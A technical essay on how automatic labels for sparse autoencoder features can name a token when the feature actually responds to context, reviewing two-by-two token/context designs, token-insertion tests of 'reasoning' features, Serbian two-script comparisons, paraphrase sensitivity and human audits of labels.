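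A concept label on a token-bound feature can be wrong and still score well. The label "lasting, enduring, eternal states" wrongly predicts that the feature fires on "permanent" and "undying", but random passages where the feature is silent rarely contain these words, so the errors go undetected. The score falls only if the label also misses real firings. For example, "references to coffee" misses a feature's firings on "coffin".

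Saving work is a good reason to use detection, but not to use random negatives. Replacing 100 random silent passages with 100 silent passages that contain the feature's usual token doesn't add work for the scorer. The pipeline has already recorded where the feature fires, and in the worked example it would find 900 suitable passages in a million tokens. If ordinary text contains too few, a language model can write them. *Beyond Token Scale* describes a design of this kind for features related to reasoning. Its silent passages keep the words on which the features fired but use them in ordinary content. If a long search finds hardly any silent uses of a common word, the token label is probably right.

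## What happens when the token is moved to a different context?

Token-matched negatives keep a feature's usual token and change the text around it. A complete test also changes the token and keeps the surrounding text. Making either change, both or neither gives four kinds of passage. Comparing the feature's activation across them shows whether the feature responds to the token, the context or the combination.

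### The two-by-two design

In the "don't stop" example, the token is "stop" and the context is a preceding "don't". "Wait" can serve as the other word and "please" as the other context. An experimenter would write many passages of each kind, run them through the model, and average the feature's activation on the last word. If *A* stands for this average, three quantities summarise the results:

token effect = ½ [(*A*(don't stop) − *A*(don't wait)) + (*A*(please stop) − *A*(please wait))]

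context effect = ½ [(*A*(don't stop) − *A*(please stop)) + (*A*(don't wait) − *A*(please wait))]

interaction = (*A*(don't stop) − *A*(please stop)) − (*A*(don't wait) − *A*(please wait))

The token effect is the average rise in activation when "stop" replaces "wait", and the context effect is the average rise when "don't" replaces "please". The interaction is how much more "don't" matters before "stop" than before "wait". With invented numbers, four possible features would look like this:

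| The feature fires on | don't stop | please stop | don't wait | please wait | Token effect | Context effect | Interaction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "stop", only after "don't" | 8 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 4 | 4 | 8 |
| "stop", in any context | 8 | 8 | 0 | 0 | 8 | 0 | 0 |
| Any verb after "don't" | 8 | 0 | 8 | 0 | 0 | 8 | 0 |
| Any "stop", but more strongly after "don't" | 8 | 2 | 0 | 0 | 5 | 3 | 6 |

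The label "the word stop" is right for the second feature and wrong for the first and third. For the fourth, it predicts where the feature fires but not how strongly.

All four features have the same activation on "don't stop" and on "please wait". Only the two middle columns distinguish them, and the standard pipeline rarely supplies those columns for the first feature.

Researchers have already used this design to study what language models learn about grammar. In *What do RNN Language Models Learn about Filler-Gap Dependencies?*, Wilcox, Levy and colleagues (2018) tested whether recurrent networks, an older type of language model, connect a word like "what" with a missing object later in the sentence. They started from "I know what the lion devoured at sunrise" and replaced "what" with "that", added "a gazelle" after "devoured", or did both. They measured how improbable the following words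 were under the model and calculated the interaction as a difference of differences.

*Hierarchical Representation in Neural Language Models* (2019) notes that nearly all of an interaction may come from one of the two conditions, which is a reason not to rely on the interaction alone. The same is true of features. A feature that fires at 8 on everything except "don't wait" has an interaction of (8 − 8) − (0 − 8) = 8, the same as the first feature in the table. Reporting all four averages avoids confusing the two.

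An SAE's cutoff can also create an interaction. Suppose "stop" adds 5 to a feature's input, "don't" adds another 5, and the activation is the amount by which the input exceeds 6. The feature then has an activation of 4 on "don't stop" and zero if either word is missing, even though the two contributions just add up. So a large interaction means that the label must mention both the word and the context, but it doesn't prove that the model represents their combination separately.

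Most experiments cover only part of the design. EleutherAI's scrambled sentences, for example, kept the token and removed its context. *Rethinking Evaluation of Sparse Autoencoders through the Representation of Polysemous Words* (Minegishi, Furuta and colleagues, 2025) used the same word in contexts that give it different meanings, and found that deeper layers and attention help separate those meanings.

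Liu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *From Input to Output*, hold the context fixed and change the token. Their labelling agent can put every token in the vocabulary into a short template, such as "The" followed by the token, and record which ones make a feature fire. They score a label by whether the feature fires on texts that fit it and does not fire on near misses. When the agent started with tokens without context, its first labels scored 72.7 out of 100, compared with 82.1 when it started with ordinary activating examples. After the agent revised its labels, with the option of changing the context in the template, the scores were 88.5 and 91.4. Tokens without context therefore seem to be a worse starting point, though revision removes most of the difference.

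### "Cup of coffee" and "cup of poison"

Ronge and colleagues tested one feature on all four kinds of passage, although they did not present the test as a two-by-two design. The feature is in layer 18 of Llama 3.1, and its label is "references to drinks, particularly wine and coffee". Their short phrases included these four:

| | On its own | After "cup of" |
|---|---|---|
| **coffee** | Silent | Fires |
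| **poison** | Silent | Fires |

Whether the feature fires depends on the context and apparently not on the choice of word. It also fires after "drank" in both "We drank coffee" and "We drank poison". The researchers also put "coffee" and "poison" after strings of nonsense to check whether the word's position was responsible.

This is the clearest case of a label taken from the tokens. In ordinary text, the words after "cup of" and "drank" are mostly names of drinks, so the pipeline marks those words, and the explainer seems to have named what they have in common. Although it wrote a category instead of a single word, it made the same mistake as labelling the "don't stop" neuron "the word stop". The label wrongly predicts that the feature fires on "coffee" by itself, and it fails to predict that the feature fires on "cup of poison".

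Two other results from Ronge and colleagues fit this explanation. They chose ten terms to match each of the labels of five coffee-related features in the same layer, and added up every feature's rescaled activations on them. On the terms for the drinks label, which included "Merlot", "Espresso" and "Latte", the drinks feature totaled only 0.48, while three of the other coffee features totaled between 1.89 and 3.38. None of the ten terms has "cup of" or "drank" in front of it.

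The second result comes from strengthening the features while Llama continued "My favorite drink is". At some strength, each of the other four features made it answer "coffee". The drinks feature instead produced "a glass of cold water" and, at a higher strength, "a glass of wine". Both answers begin with a serving, "a glass of", which is close to the context where the feature fires.

Another feature, in layer 17, is labeled "topics related to coffee, including its origins, effects, and cultural significance", and it depends on context as the label suggests. It fires on "Africa" in "coffee from Africa" but not in "zebras from Africa". "Africa" would have been the wrong label, and the explainer avoided it, perhaps because the feature fires on many different words in passages about coffee.

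The "exposure to hazards" feature shows the opposite pattern, firing on "exposure" even in writing about photography. But Ronge and colleagues did not report a matching test that describes hazards without using the word "exposure". The layer 18 feature for "mentions of coffee and related terms" also fires on its word, "coffee", even after a string of nonsense words.

These are selected examples. Ronge and colleagues say they lacked the resources for a representative study and wanted to caution against generalising from the successful cases in the literature. Their contexts are only a few words long, and the paper shows activation as shading in the text, so the size of the token and context effects is unknown.

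### Inserting "reasoning" words into ordinary text

Ma and colleagues moved tokens into new contexts on a much larger scale. They studied features that fire more on step-by-step reasoning than on other text. Researchers often take such features to represent reasoning, but reasoning text also contains more words like "wait" and "let", and the features may simply respond to those words.

To find candidates, they used 1,000 passages of reasoning and 1,000 passages of ordinary web text, each up to 64 tokens long. They recorded every feature's highest activation in each passage and ranked the features by Cohen's *d*, a standard measure of the difference between two groups:

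*d* = (average on reasoning − average on web text) / pooled standard deviation

Candidate features needed a *d* of at least 0.3 and had to pass two further statistical checks. The 100 highest-ranked went on to the next step. Ma and colleagues repeated this for each configuration (a combination of model, layer and reasoning dataset). In the 14 main configurations, the candidates' average *d* ranged from 0.68 to 1.04, so they did distinguish reasoning from web text.

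The next step was to take the tokens on which a candidate fired most strongly in reasoning text and insert some of them into web text. If the feature represented reasoning, a few extra words should hardly affect it. Ma and colleagues compared 500 web passages with and without insertions, using eight methods:

- Four methods use three single tokens. They put them at the start, scatter them through the text, substitute them for random words, or add them as a list with commas.
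- Two methods insert short phrases on which the feature fires strongly, either two phrases of two tokens or one phrase of three.
- Two methods insert tokens together with the words that often come before them.

They then calculated *d* between the passages with and without insertions, and classified each feature by the method with the largest effect. The third column below converts *d* into the probability that a passage with insertions has a higher activation than one without, assuming activations are normally distributed. The last column averages the results over the 14 main configurations.

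| Class | *d* | Probability of a higher activation | Share of candidates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Token-driven | 0.8 or more | 71% or more | 44% |
| Partially token-driven | 0.5 to 0.8 | 64% to 71% | 12% |
| Weakly token-driven | 0.2 to 0.5 | 56% to 64% | 18% |
| Context-dependent | Below 0.2, or not significant | Below 56%, or not significant | 26% |

Ma and colleagues combine the first three classes and report that 45% to 90% of candidates responded to the insertions across 22 configurations. That range matches the 14 main configurations, but including the other eight, which cover three more models and two other ways of ranking candidates, widens it to 43% to 96%. The strictest class is much smaller, with 23 to 66 features per 100 in the main configurations.

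| Model | Token-driven | Any of the first three classes |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 12B, three layers | 23% to 54% | 45% to 83% |
| Gemma 3 4B, three layers | 39% to 66% | 72% to 90% |
| DeepSeek's reasoning version of Llama 8B | 25% to 46% | 59% to 77% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 26% to 37% | 67% to 83% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 6% to 8% | 43% to 46% |
| Gemma 2 2B | 1% to 2% | 43% to 56% |
| Gemma 3 4B, one layer, other rankings | 59% to 65% | 95% to 96% |

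For the two Gemma 2 models, almost all the responses are small or medium. Both the models and the SAEs differ between rows, so it is unclear which explains the difference. Either way, a figure such as "up to 90%" for one model does not automatically apply to another.

### What the insertions can show

Classifying each feature by the best of eight methods produces few responses by chance because the samples are large. With 500 passages in each group and no real effect, a *d* of 0.2 or more would occur less than once in a thousand comparisons, so eight attempts per feature would add fewer than one false response per 100 features.

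A more serious problem is that some methods insert context along with the token. The "don't stop" neuron would probably count as token-driven, because its strongest two-token phrase is "don't stop", and inserting that phrase into any web page would make the neuron fire. Ma and colleagues report which methods worked best for only one configuration, layer 22 of Gemma 3 12B on mathematics problems. There, placing three single tokens at the start had the largest effect for 69.7% of features, while the methods that add preceding words accounted for a small share. In that layer, at least, most responses probably do not depend on inserting a ready-made phrase.

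However, the start of a passage is an unusual position. The inserted tokens have no ordinary text before them, and three tokens in a row can form a phrase, such as "I need to". Position alone can also matter, since Lin and colleagues found features that fire almost only on the first token of a request. If the tokens were sufficient by themselves, scattering them through the text should work about as well as putting them together at the start. Comparing the two methods feature by feature would test this.

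The size of the response is also less clear than it appears from the means. In the same layer, the mean activation was 417 on web text, 550 after insertion and 558 on reasoning text, which Ma and colleagues describe as parity. But the medians were 26, 69 and 144, so inserting tokens raised the median only about a third of the way from web text to reasoning text. A few features with very high activations probably account for most of the mean.

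Inserting a token into web text is like comparing "please stop" with "please wait" in the two-by-two design. It shows whether the token has an effect outside its usual context, but not whether the context adds anything. The fourth feature in the table of invented numbers fires at 8 on "stop" after "don't" and at 2 on any other "stop". It could easily count as token-driven, although most of its activation on "don't stop" depends on "don't". So a token-driven feature in this experiment is not necessarily token-bound.

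The test can also miss token-bound features. If a feature fires on every "the", inserting another "the" has little effect, because nearly every 64-token passage already contains one. The test would then classify the feature as context-dependent. This is probably rare here, since a feature that fires on such a common word would seldom distinguish reasoning from web text well enough to be selected.

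Token concentration is also a poor guide to how features respond. In layer 17 of Gemma 3 4B, on mathematics problems, only 32 of the 100 candidates had more than half of their activation on 30 tokens, yet 90 of the 100 responded to the insertions. A feature can fire on hundreds of different words and still fire when three of its top tokens are inserted.

For labelling, the experiment mainly concerns the opposite of surface token bias, since many features interpreted as "reasoning" features turned out to respond to particular words. That interpretation came from the method that selected the features, and no explainer wrote labels for them. The result fits Ma and colleagues' theorem that sparse codes keep simple recurring cues, but it applies only to features chosen for their association with reasoning. The share of features that respond to particular words could be quite different among features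 in general.

### The search for counterexamples

Features in the context-dependent class could still represent reasoning, since inserting tokens had no clear effect on them. Ma and colleagues tested up to 20 of these per configuration with Gemini 3 Pro, a Google model. Gemini received a feature's strongest tokens and several reasoning passages with the activation on each token. It then proposed a pattern that might explain the firing and wrote two kinds of text to test it:

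- Text without reasoning that contains the pattern. This counted as a counterexample if the feature fired at more than half of its highest activation on the reasoning passages.
- Paraphrases of the passages on which the feature fired most strongly, with the same reasoning in different words. These counted if the activation stayed below a twentieth of that maximum.

Gemini wrote five texts of each kind per round and stopped once it had three counterexamples of each kind, or after ten rounds. It then judged whether the feature was a genuine reasoning feature, which had to fire reliably on reasoning, not fire on text that merely shares its phrases, and keep firing when the wording changed.

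None of the 248 features tested in the main configurations met these criteria, and Gemini rejected 236 of them with high confidence. Another 126 features from the remaining configurations failed.

Gemini usually found exceptions easily, although the criteria are strict and a determined search might find some for almost any feature. In ten rounds, it could write 50 texts of each kind, and three successes out of 50 would be a failure rate of only 6%. But of the 153 features for which Ma and colleagues give the number of rounds, three-quarters took no more than two. For these features, at least three of at most ten texts succeeded in each direction.

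The experiment lacks a comparison with features that should pass, so it is hard to know how much of the result is specific to reasoning. Running the same search on the layer 17 coffee feature, for example, would show whether a feature with a well-supported topic also fails.

Some of the counterexamples are also debatable. One text in the "non-reasoning" group begins "First, I need to determine if the car tires are properly inflated" and goes on to work out which tyre looks low, which is practical reasoning even if it involves no mathematics. Some paraphrases also lose the reasoning. For a feature that fires on passages planning how to discuss the ethics of AI, Gemini's paraphrase only asserts that the risks are greatest during data collection. Others are more convincing. One feature did not fire on a paraphrase that still calculates how many stickers Jane has left after giving away four of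 her seven.

Ma and colleagues limit their conclusion to single features selected by this method. They note that reasoning could be spread across many features, or that a feature could respond to both a verbal cue and part of the reasoning.

Gemini's published descriptions cover all 20 features tested in one configuration, layer 22 of Gemma 3 4B on general questions. A few describe vocabulary. For example, one feature reportedly responds to nouns like "process", "question" and "topic" in any kind of text. That sounds like a token-driven feature, although the insertion test did not identify it as one. Three inserted tokens may be too few to detect a feature that responds to many words.

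Most of the other descriptions concern phrases or sentence patterns, so these features appear to depend on context but not on reasoning. Two of them fire on "I" in the phrase "First, I need to". One activated about equally in sentences about planning a solution and about wiping a table. The other fired on a passage that begins "First, I need to catch my breath". Both resemble the "don't stop" neuron, and an explainer that saw only "I" marked could easily label them "the word I".

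Gemini's description can't be quite right either, because when the model processes "I", its context includes "First," but not "need to". A label such as "'I' after an opening 'First,'" would fit the same examples, and sentences like "First, I went home" would test it.

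## What happens when the meaning stays and the tokens change?

Moving a token to a new context shows whether it is enough to make a feature fire, but testing whether the feature needs that token requires rewriting the passage in other words. The label "lasting, enduring, eternal states" predicts that the feature also fires on "permanent", while the label "the word forever" predicts that it doesn't, so the second label is wrong if the feature fires on the rewritten passage.

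If the feature does not activate on the reworded text, the concept label is in doubt, but the token label may still be wrong. For example, the "don't stop" neuron would presumably not fire on "keep going". That result is consistent with the label "the word stop", but this label omits the "don't".

Paraphrases often change the meaning slightly, as some of Gemini's did in Ma and colleagues' experiment. A language with two alphabets avoids this problem.

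### One language in two scripts

People write Serbian in both Latin and Cyrillic letters, and a program can convert one into the other without loss. The conversion keeps every word and its meaning but changes the tokens. *How Far Do Auto-Interpretation Labels Generalize* (Karne, 2026) used this conversion to test SAE features and their labels.

The test uses 300 sentences from FLORES+, a collection of professional translations, with about 100 each from news, educational and travel texts. Each sentence appears in English, Russian, Serbian Cyrillic and Serbian Latin. Every version also has a paraphrase and an unrelated sentence of similar length, which makes 3,600 texts. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote the English paraphrases and translated them. Native speakers accepted 96% of the paraphrases in English, 91% in Russian and 71% in Serbian, and corrected the rest.

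Karne ran the texts through Gemma 3 27B and recorded which of the 16,384 SAE features in each layer fired on the last token. The overlap between two texts is the number of features that fire on both, divided by the number that fire on at least one. These are the averages over all layers:

| What differs | Texts compared | Overlap |
|---|---|---|
| Script | A Serbian sentence in Latin and in Cyrillic | 0.73 |
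| Wording | An English sentence and its English paraphrase | 0.63 |
| Language | A Serbian and a Russian version, both in Cyrillic | 0.50 |
| Script, wording and language | An English sentence and its Russian paraphrase | 0.39 |
| Everything, including meaning | An English sentence and an unrelated Russian one | 0.13 |

In a middle layer, about 22 features fire per text. Two sets of that size have an overlap of 0.39 if they share about 12 features, and 0.13 if they share about five. An English sentence and its Russian paraphrase share hardly any tokens, so most of the roughly seven additional shared features probably respond to meaning. The overlap was highest in the lower-middle layers, at 0.57.

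Changing the script had less effect than changing the words. Karne had found the same in a 30-sentence pilot, *One Language, Two Scripts* (2026), where the overlap was 0.58 between scripts, 0.54 between paraphrases and 0.28 between unrelated sentences.

A sentence takes 45 tokens on average in Cyrillic and 39.5 in Latin script, but the size of this gap accounts for only 3% of the variation in script overlap from sentence to sentence. Comparing token counts can't show whether the identity of the tokens matters, because the words have different tokens in the two scripts in every pair.

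Testing only the last token, presumably a full stop in most of these texts, also limits the result. Features for the topic of the whole sentence may still fire there, but a feature that fires only on the word for "skier" mid-sentence does not count as active. The comparison therefore includes hardly any token-bound features for ordinary words, so the high overlap does not show that they are rare. When Karne averaged over all tokens instead, the four kinds of change kept the same order but stood out less clearly from their baselines.

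Verma, Chatterjee and colleagues (2026) reached nearly the opposite conclusion in *Multilingual Language Models Encode Script Over Linguistic Structure*. They converted text in languages such as Hindi into Latin letters and looked for neurons and SAE features that fire mainly for one language. The sets for the original and converted text typically had an overlap below 0.3. Karne points out that models rarely see such converted text, whereas both Serbian scripts are in everyday use. The choice of features may matter just as much, since a feature that identifies a language is more likely to depend on script than a feature for a topic is.

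### Features that fall silent in Serbian

To test labels, Karne collected pairs of a feature and a sentence where the feature fires on both the English original and the Russian paraphrase. The labels came from Neuronpedia, with Claude Sonnet 4.5 as the explainer. A second language model removed features whose labels describe something other than content. The miss rate for another version *c* of the sentences is

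miss rate(*c*) = number of pairs where the feature is silent on *c* / number of all pairs

| Layer | Pairs | English paraphrase | Russian original | Serbian, Latin | Serbian, Cyrillic | Cyrillic rate / Latin rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 1,072 | 14.8% | 16.6% | 20.8% | 21.3% | 1.02 |
| 31 | 2,236 | 9.2% | 13.7% | 20.4% | 22.6% | 1.11 |
| 40 | 2,143 | 9.1% | 15.6% | 22.2% | 25.9% | 1.17 |
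| 53 | 1,392 | 7.3% | 15.4% | 25.6% | 34.6% | 1.35 |

In layer 53, the two Serbian versions have an average miss rate of 30.1%, about four times the rate for English paraphrases but only twice the rate for Russian. The gap between Serbian and English is largest in this layer, while in layer 16 the ratio is only 1.4. The selection favours English and Russian, because every feature had already fired on a version of the sentence in those languages. Karne therefore treats the gap between Serbian and the other two as an upper limit.

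The comparison between the two scripts does not have this problem, since neither script was used to select features. The scripts are statistically indistinguishable in layer 16, but from layer 31 on, features miss Cyrillic more often. The sentences are the same in both scripts, so meaning can't explain this difference.

Karne concludes that the features respond to meaning, since they fire on sentences that have little else in common, but that their labels overstate how widely they respond. For example, a layer 40 feature labeled "Olympic athletes" fires on a sentence about a Polish skier in English, Russian and Latin-script Serbian, but not in Cyrillic-script Serbian.

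Miss rates are higher for the versions that probably had less training text. English is the main language of 40% to 45% of pages in a large web crawl, Russian of 6% to 7%, and Serbian of less than 0.3%. An estimated 70% of Serbian usage is in Latin script. This is only a correlation across four versions, but results from smaller models are consistent with it. In layer 22 of Gemma 3 1B, features miss 54% of the Serbian versions and 6% of the English paraphrases. A model that small may understand Serbian poorly, in which case an inactive feature would correctly show that the model has not recognised the topic.

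The miss rate gives little information about individual labels, because it is calculated without checking whether a label applies to the sentence. With Gemini as the explainer, the ratio between scripts in layer 53 is 1.36 instead of 1.35, and keeping all features regardless of label gives similar results.

Karne examined 60 misses by hand to check whether the labels applied. About 92% of the labels fit the feature's top examples at least partly, but the labelled concept was at least partly present in only 58% of the missed sentences. In the other cases, the feature had fired in English and Russian on a sentence that the label does not cover. For example, one published feature labelled "emergency preparedness" fires on a sentence about negotiators and prisoners' demands in every version except Cyrillic, so the label was already a poor guide to the feature in English.

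Karne's filter removed the 1,413 of 5,238 labels that described surface form, such as script, formatting or specific tokens. Karne had looked up labels for features that fired in both English and Russian, so some of the removed labels may show surface token bias, naming a token when the feature responds to meaning. Others may be right, because a feature for full stops would also fire at the end of both the English and the Russian sentence.

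In layer 16, the features that the filter removed fired in about 25 sentences each, compared with fewer than four for those it kept. This suggests that some of the removed features respond to something as common as a full stop. In layer 53, the averages were about four for the removed features and 2.5 for the kept ones, so surface labels there are more likely to be mistakes. Testing the removed features on unrelated sentences with the same punctuation would help to distinguish those that respond to punctuation from those that are mislabelled.

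### New texts modelled on the activating examples

Anyone running a paraphrase test must decide which meaning to preserve. If they take that meaning from the feature's label and the label is wrong, they will test the wrong texts. Tian, Tian and Hu (2025), in *Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity*, avoided this problem by not using the label.

Tian and colleagues gave GPT-4.1 mini 15 activating examples for each feature, with the firing tokens marked and ten tokens on either side. The model then wrote ten new texts that shared whatever the examples had in common. A feature's sensitivity is the proportion of these texts on which it fires. In early trials, adding an automatic label to the prompt made the new texts less likely to activate the feature. They believe the labels were sometimes too general.

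The main test used an SAE with about a million features on layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B. It included features from a random sample of 10,000 if they had at least 15 activating examples in two million tokens and at least 90% of those examples still activated the feature after shortening. Only 2,061 features qualified, and the shortening rule probably removed many that depend on distant context.

Most of the remaining features had high sensitivity, but a good label score did not guarantee it. The correlation between the two was only 0.24. These are the results for the 1,347 features whose labels scored at least 0.9:

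| Sensitivity | Features | Share |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 or less | 82 | 6.1% |
| 0.2 or less | 23 | 1.7% |
| 0 | 8 | 0.6% |

The eight features in the last row never fired on the new texts. For three of them, the texts began with the words that should have activated the feature, which may be why it didn't fire. About 30% of all the new texts had five or fewer tokens before those words. Most of these still activated the feature, but they failed more often than texts where the words came later.

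Tian and colleagues also checked whether the failed texts resembled the examples. Human judges, who did not know where each text came from, rated 79% of 62 failed texts as indistinguishable from the activating examples, compared with 83% of real activating examples. The failed texts were therefore good imitations by human standards, but the judges could have missed the property the feature responds to. Someone writing a label from the same examples would probably miss it too.

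Sensitivity falls as dictionaries grow. In this layer, SAEs with 65,000 features had an average sensitivity of 0.92 to 0.94, and those with a million had 0.85 to 0.87. Labels for features in larger dictionaries are therefore more likely to cover text that doesn't activate the feature, even if they describe the activating examples well.

A feature can have high sensitivity without following meaning, because the new texts often keep the original word. In the illustration of the method, both the examples and the new texts mention watermelon, so a feature that responds only to the token "watermelon" would get a perfect score. The "don't stop" neuron would also get a perfect score if every new text contained "don't stop", even if its label were "the word stop".

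Sorting the failed texts by whether they keep the feature's usual token would take almost no effort and could provide more evidence about token labels. A failed text that keeps the token is a token-matched negative and counts against a token label. If the text uses a different word, the feature's failure to activate is consistent with the label.

### Why a feature can miss its own meaning

A feature can fail to activate on text that matches its label because the label is inaccurate. *SAEExplainer* (2026) describes a feature that Neuronpedia labels as related to third-person singular verbs, although it fires on the word "Hates" in film titles. Texts written from that label do not activate it. An accurate label would have to include both the word and the context.

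Sometimes the concept is spread over several features. Turner, Jermyn and Batson reported this for well-known features of Claude 3 Sonnet in Anthropic's Transformer Circuits Thread in July 2024. They had a newer Claude model search 160,000 snippets of text for the concepts in the features' labels. The features did not fire on most of the snippets that the model rated as highly relevant. For example, the brain science feature did not fire on a passage about the growth of axons. Other features often fired where the brain science feature did not, including one that tends to fire near the word "brain". A label such as "brain science" is too broad for any one of these features, even if together they cover the subject.

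An SAE can also drop a feature for reasons that have little to do with meaning. *Active Budget Can Kill Sensitivity* (Huang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) examines SAEs that keep only the *k* highest-scoring features. A paraphrase changes all the scores slightly, so a feature just above the cutoff can fall below it. In GPT-2, features closest to the cutoff disappeared after 94% of paraphrases, and those farthest from it after 0.6%. One rare feature fell from rank 128, the last rank kept, to rank 155 after a paraphrase that preserved the sentence's content.

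Raising *k* from 32 to 128 allows more features to be active at once, but the share of paraphrases on which rare features stayed active fell from 65% to 50%, because the scores around the cutoff lie closer together. Karne's SAEs use a separate threshold for each feature, so one feature's score does not determine whether another is active. Still, about 12% of the active features in layer 31 were within 10% of their threshold, and a small change could turn them off.

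Even adding a word can switch features off. Bolik, Stöpler and Andrzejak (2026), in *Beyond a Bag of Features*, compared the features active on a noun before and after they put adjectives in front of it. Typically 20% to 60% of the noun's features were no longer active, even though a yellow shovel is still a shovel, and the loss grew with the number of adjectives. One possible cause is absorption, in which a more specific feature fires in place of a general one. Bolik and colleagues doubt that this explains most of the loss, since SAEs designed to reduce absorption showed much the same pattern.

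These failures make it risky to give a feature a token label just because it doesn't fire on a paraphrase. Suppose a feature for the topic of coffee fires on a passage with the word "coffee" but falls just below its threshold when a paraphrase mentions espresso instead. A researcher who concluded that the feature needs the word "coffee" would replace a correct label with a token label. Checking the feature's score before the cutoff would reveal the near miss, and testing more paraphrases would show whether the feature consistently fails to fire. Firing is stronger evidence than not firing, because a feature that clearly fires on several passages without its usual word cannot require that word.

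## How often do human checks find labels that miss the context?

No one has yet counted how often explainers give token labels to context-dependent features. The two closest audits have no category for surface token bias, so they are only indirect evidence of how common it is. In one, researchers checked 50 labels by hand and rejected 19. In the other, three experts sorted all 16,384 features of an SAE, using a classifier for most of them.

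### Fifty labels checked by hand

Parkhamchuk and Payne took the first 50 features of an SAE trained on layer 20 of Gemma 2 2B and labelled them with Delphi, using Claude Haiku 4.5 as the explainer. Taking the first 50 instead of a random sample probably introduced little bias, because the numbering in this kind of SAE is normally arbitrary.

A label had to account for most of the feature's firings, fit into one or two short sentences, survive edge cases and weak firings, have clear limits, and mention any clear effect on the model's output. The 19 labels that failed at least one of these criteria had four kinds of problem:

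| Problem | Labels |
|---|---|
| Too broad or too narrow | 7 |
| Describes the input, although the feature is better explained by its effect on the output | 7 |
| Factually wrong | 2 |
| Unclear or too long | 3 |

With only 50 features, a failure rate of 38% is consistent with a true rate anywhere from about 26% to 52%.

The label "the word stop" would be too broad for the "don't stop" neuron, but the first row also includes labels that are too narrow. If all seven labels in that row and one of the two factual errors were token labels, the share would be 8 of 50, or 16%. The real share is probably lower, although the other rows could also contain token labels. For example, the "the" feature that makes "denominator" more likely could count as an output feature even if its label omits the mathematical context.

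One of the factual errors does look like a token label. Delphi attributed a feature's firing to the preposition "on", while Parkhamchuk and Payne found that the feature responds to nouns related to television. The preposition and these nouns occur together in phrases like "on TV". The error is surface token bias if the feature fires on "on" in passages about television. If it fires on "TV", the explainer made a different mistake by naming a neighbouring word instead of the marked one.

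The token label "video" would fail more clearly for another feature. It fires on the word in connection with recorded evidence, but test sentences about music videos showed that it does not respond to the word in general. Delphi also tended to list tokens when a broader description was possible. One of its labels used 89 words to describe days of the week and time ranges, when the pattern was information about time in formal event announcements. Parkhamchuk and Payne counted this label as technically correct but unreadable.

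The other factual error involves a feature that fires on tokens ending in "u". Delphi labeled it "short substrings", which correctly suggests that the feature depends on spelling but omits the "u".

Tian and colleagues measured the sensitivity of features, not labels, and found that most of the features they tested had high sensitivity. Parkhamchuk and Payne describe labels that are too broad or too narrow as sensitivity failures, and they cite Tian and colleagues as showing the opposite, that most interpretable features have poor sensitivity.

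### Why did the experts' labels score so badly?

Parkhamchuk and Payne then built an agent to correct these failures. It could look at firings of every strength, propose a label, and test it by writing some texts that should make the feature fire and others that should not. Some of the texts came in pairs that differed only in the element under test. The agent could also strengthen the feature to see how the model's output changed. It then scored and revised its label.

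For 27 features, they compared the agent's labels with Delphi's and with labels written by human interpretability experts. The experts tested their own prompts on Neuronpedia and strengthened features. The embedding score in this table measures how similar a label and a passage are in meaning, without having a scorer apply the label.

| Score | Experts | Agent | Delphi |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detection | 58.0% | 80.9% | 85.1% |
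| Fuzzing | 58.9% | 76.5% | 78.8% |
| Embedding | 85.9% | 87.5% | 87.5% |
| Average of the three | 67.6% | 81.6% | 83.8% |
| Features with the best score | 1 | 13 | 13 |

The experts' labels scored barely better than guessing on detection and fuzzing. Parkhamchuk and Payne suggest that the scorer may handle labels with qualifications poorly, or that the features may have no clean description.

One feature strongly supports the first explanation. Delphi's label for it, "The phrase 'so far'", scored 97.5% on detection, while the expert's label, which also covered "thus far" and "to date", scored 59%. Every passage that fits Delphi's label also fits the expert's, so if the scorer made no mistakes, the expert's label could do worse only on silent passages containing "thus far" or "to date". Detection accuracy averages the results for firing and silent passages, so about 77% of the silent passages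 would have to contain one of these phrases to explain the 38.5-point gap. Random passages rarely contain either, so the scorer must have misapplied the expert's label.

The expert's label is also flawed. According to it, the feature fires on the "so" in "so far", but the model has not yet reached "far" when it processes "so". Either the feature fires on "far", or it fires on "so" when the earlier text makes "far" likely.

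On another feature, an expert's label about grammatical words in nonstandard uses held up in manual tests but scored 30.5% on detection and 26.5% on fuzzing. An uninformative label should score about 50%. Reversing the scorer's answers would have raised these scores to 69.5% and 73.5%, so the label apparently contained information that the scorer applied backwards. The experts were also only 1.6 points behind Delphi on embedding scores, which fits this explanation because no scorer had to apply their labels there.

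The second explanation can't account for the gap between experts and Delphi, since both labelled the same features. It may explain why some features score lower than others with every method. Parkhamchuk and Payne grouped the 27 features by the share of their total activation that falls on their most common token:

| Share on the most common token | Features | Experts | Agent | Delphi |
|---|---|---|---|---|
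| 50% or more | 5 | 70.0% | 91.6% | 89.5% |
| 20% to 50% | 12 | 70.2% | 83.1% | 87.2% |
| 10% to 20% | 5 | 67.0% | 75.6% | 77.6% |
| Below 10% | 5 | 59.5% | 74.2% | 76.2% |

Features that fire on many different tokens may be hard to describe in one sentence. Weak firings, which make up more than 98% of the total, also look much noisier than the top examples. But three of the four groups contain only five features, and the standard tests are especially easy to pass when naming one token is enough. The explanation "Month names in temporal contexts" scored 95% on detection and 99% on fuzzing for one feature, although "in temporal contexts" excludes hardly any month names.

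The experts' labels may still be less accurate than they seem. Parkhamchuk and Payne call these labels better because they meet the five criteria, but the experts wrote them to meet those criteria. A more independent test would apply both sets of labels to passages where the feature's token appears in other contexts.

The agent's result is also weak evidence on whether testing hypotheses improves labels. As Parkhamchuk and Payne revised its instructions, the agent moved towards Delphi's style because that style scored higher. In one run, it tested four theories about a feature and then reworded the label 45 times for a gain of 2%. In others, it found the right label partway through and replaced it with a worse one. A simple script that tried several labelling strategies and kept the highest-scoring label beat both Delphi and the agent.

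### Three experts and a classifier

Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *DECODE*, built an interface for reviewing labels and tested it with three interpretability researchers. They used an SAE for layer 31 of Gemma 2 9B. Every feature came with 20 activating examples from four levels of strength, and with labels from three explainers: Llama 3.1 70B, GPT-4o mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite. In about two hours, each expert sorted features into five categories:

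- **Well-explained:** the labels fit the examples.
- **Missed syntax:** the labels omit a surface pattern, such as a shared word part.
- **Missed context:** the labels omit a shared topic, domain or tone.
- **Noisy activation:** the examples have no coherent pattern.
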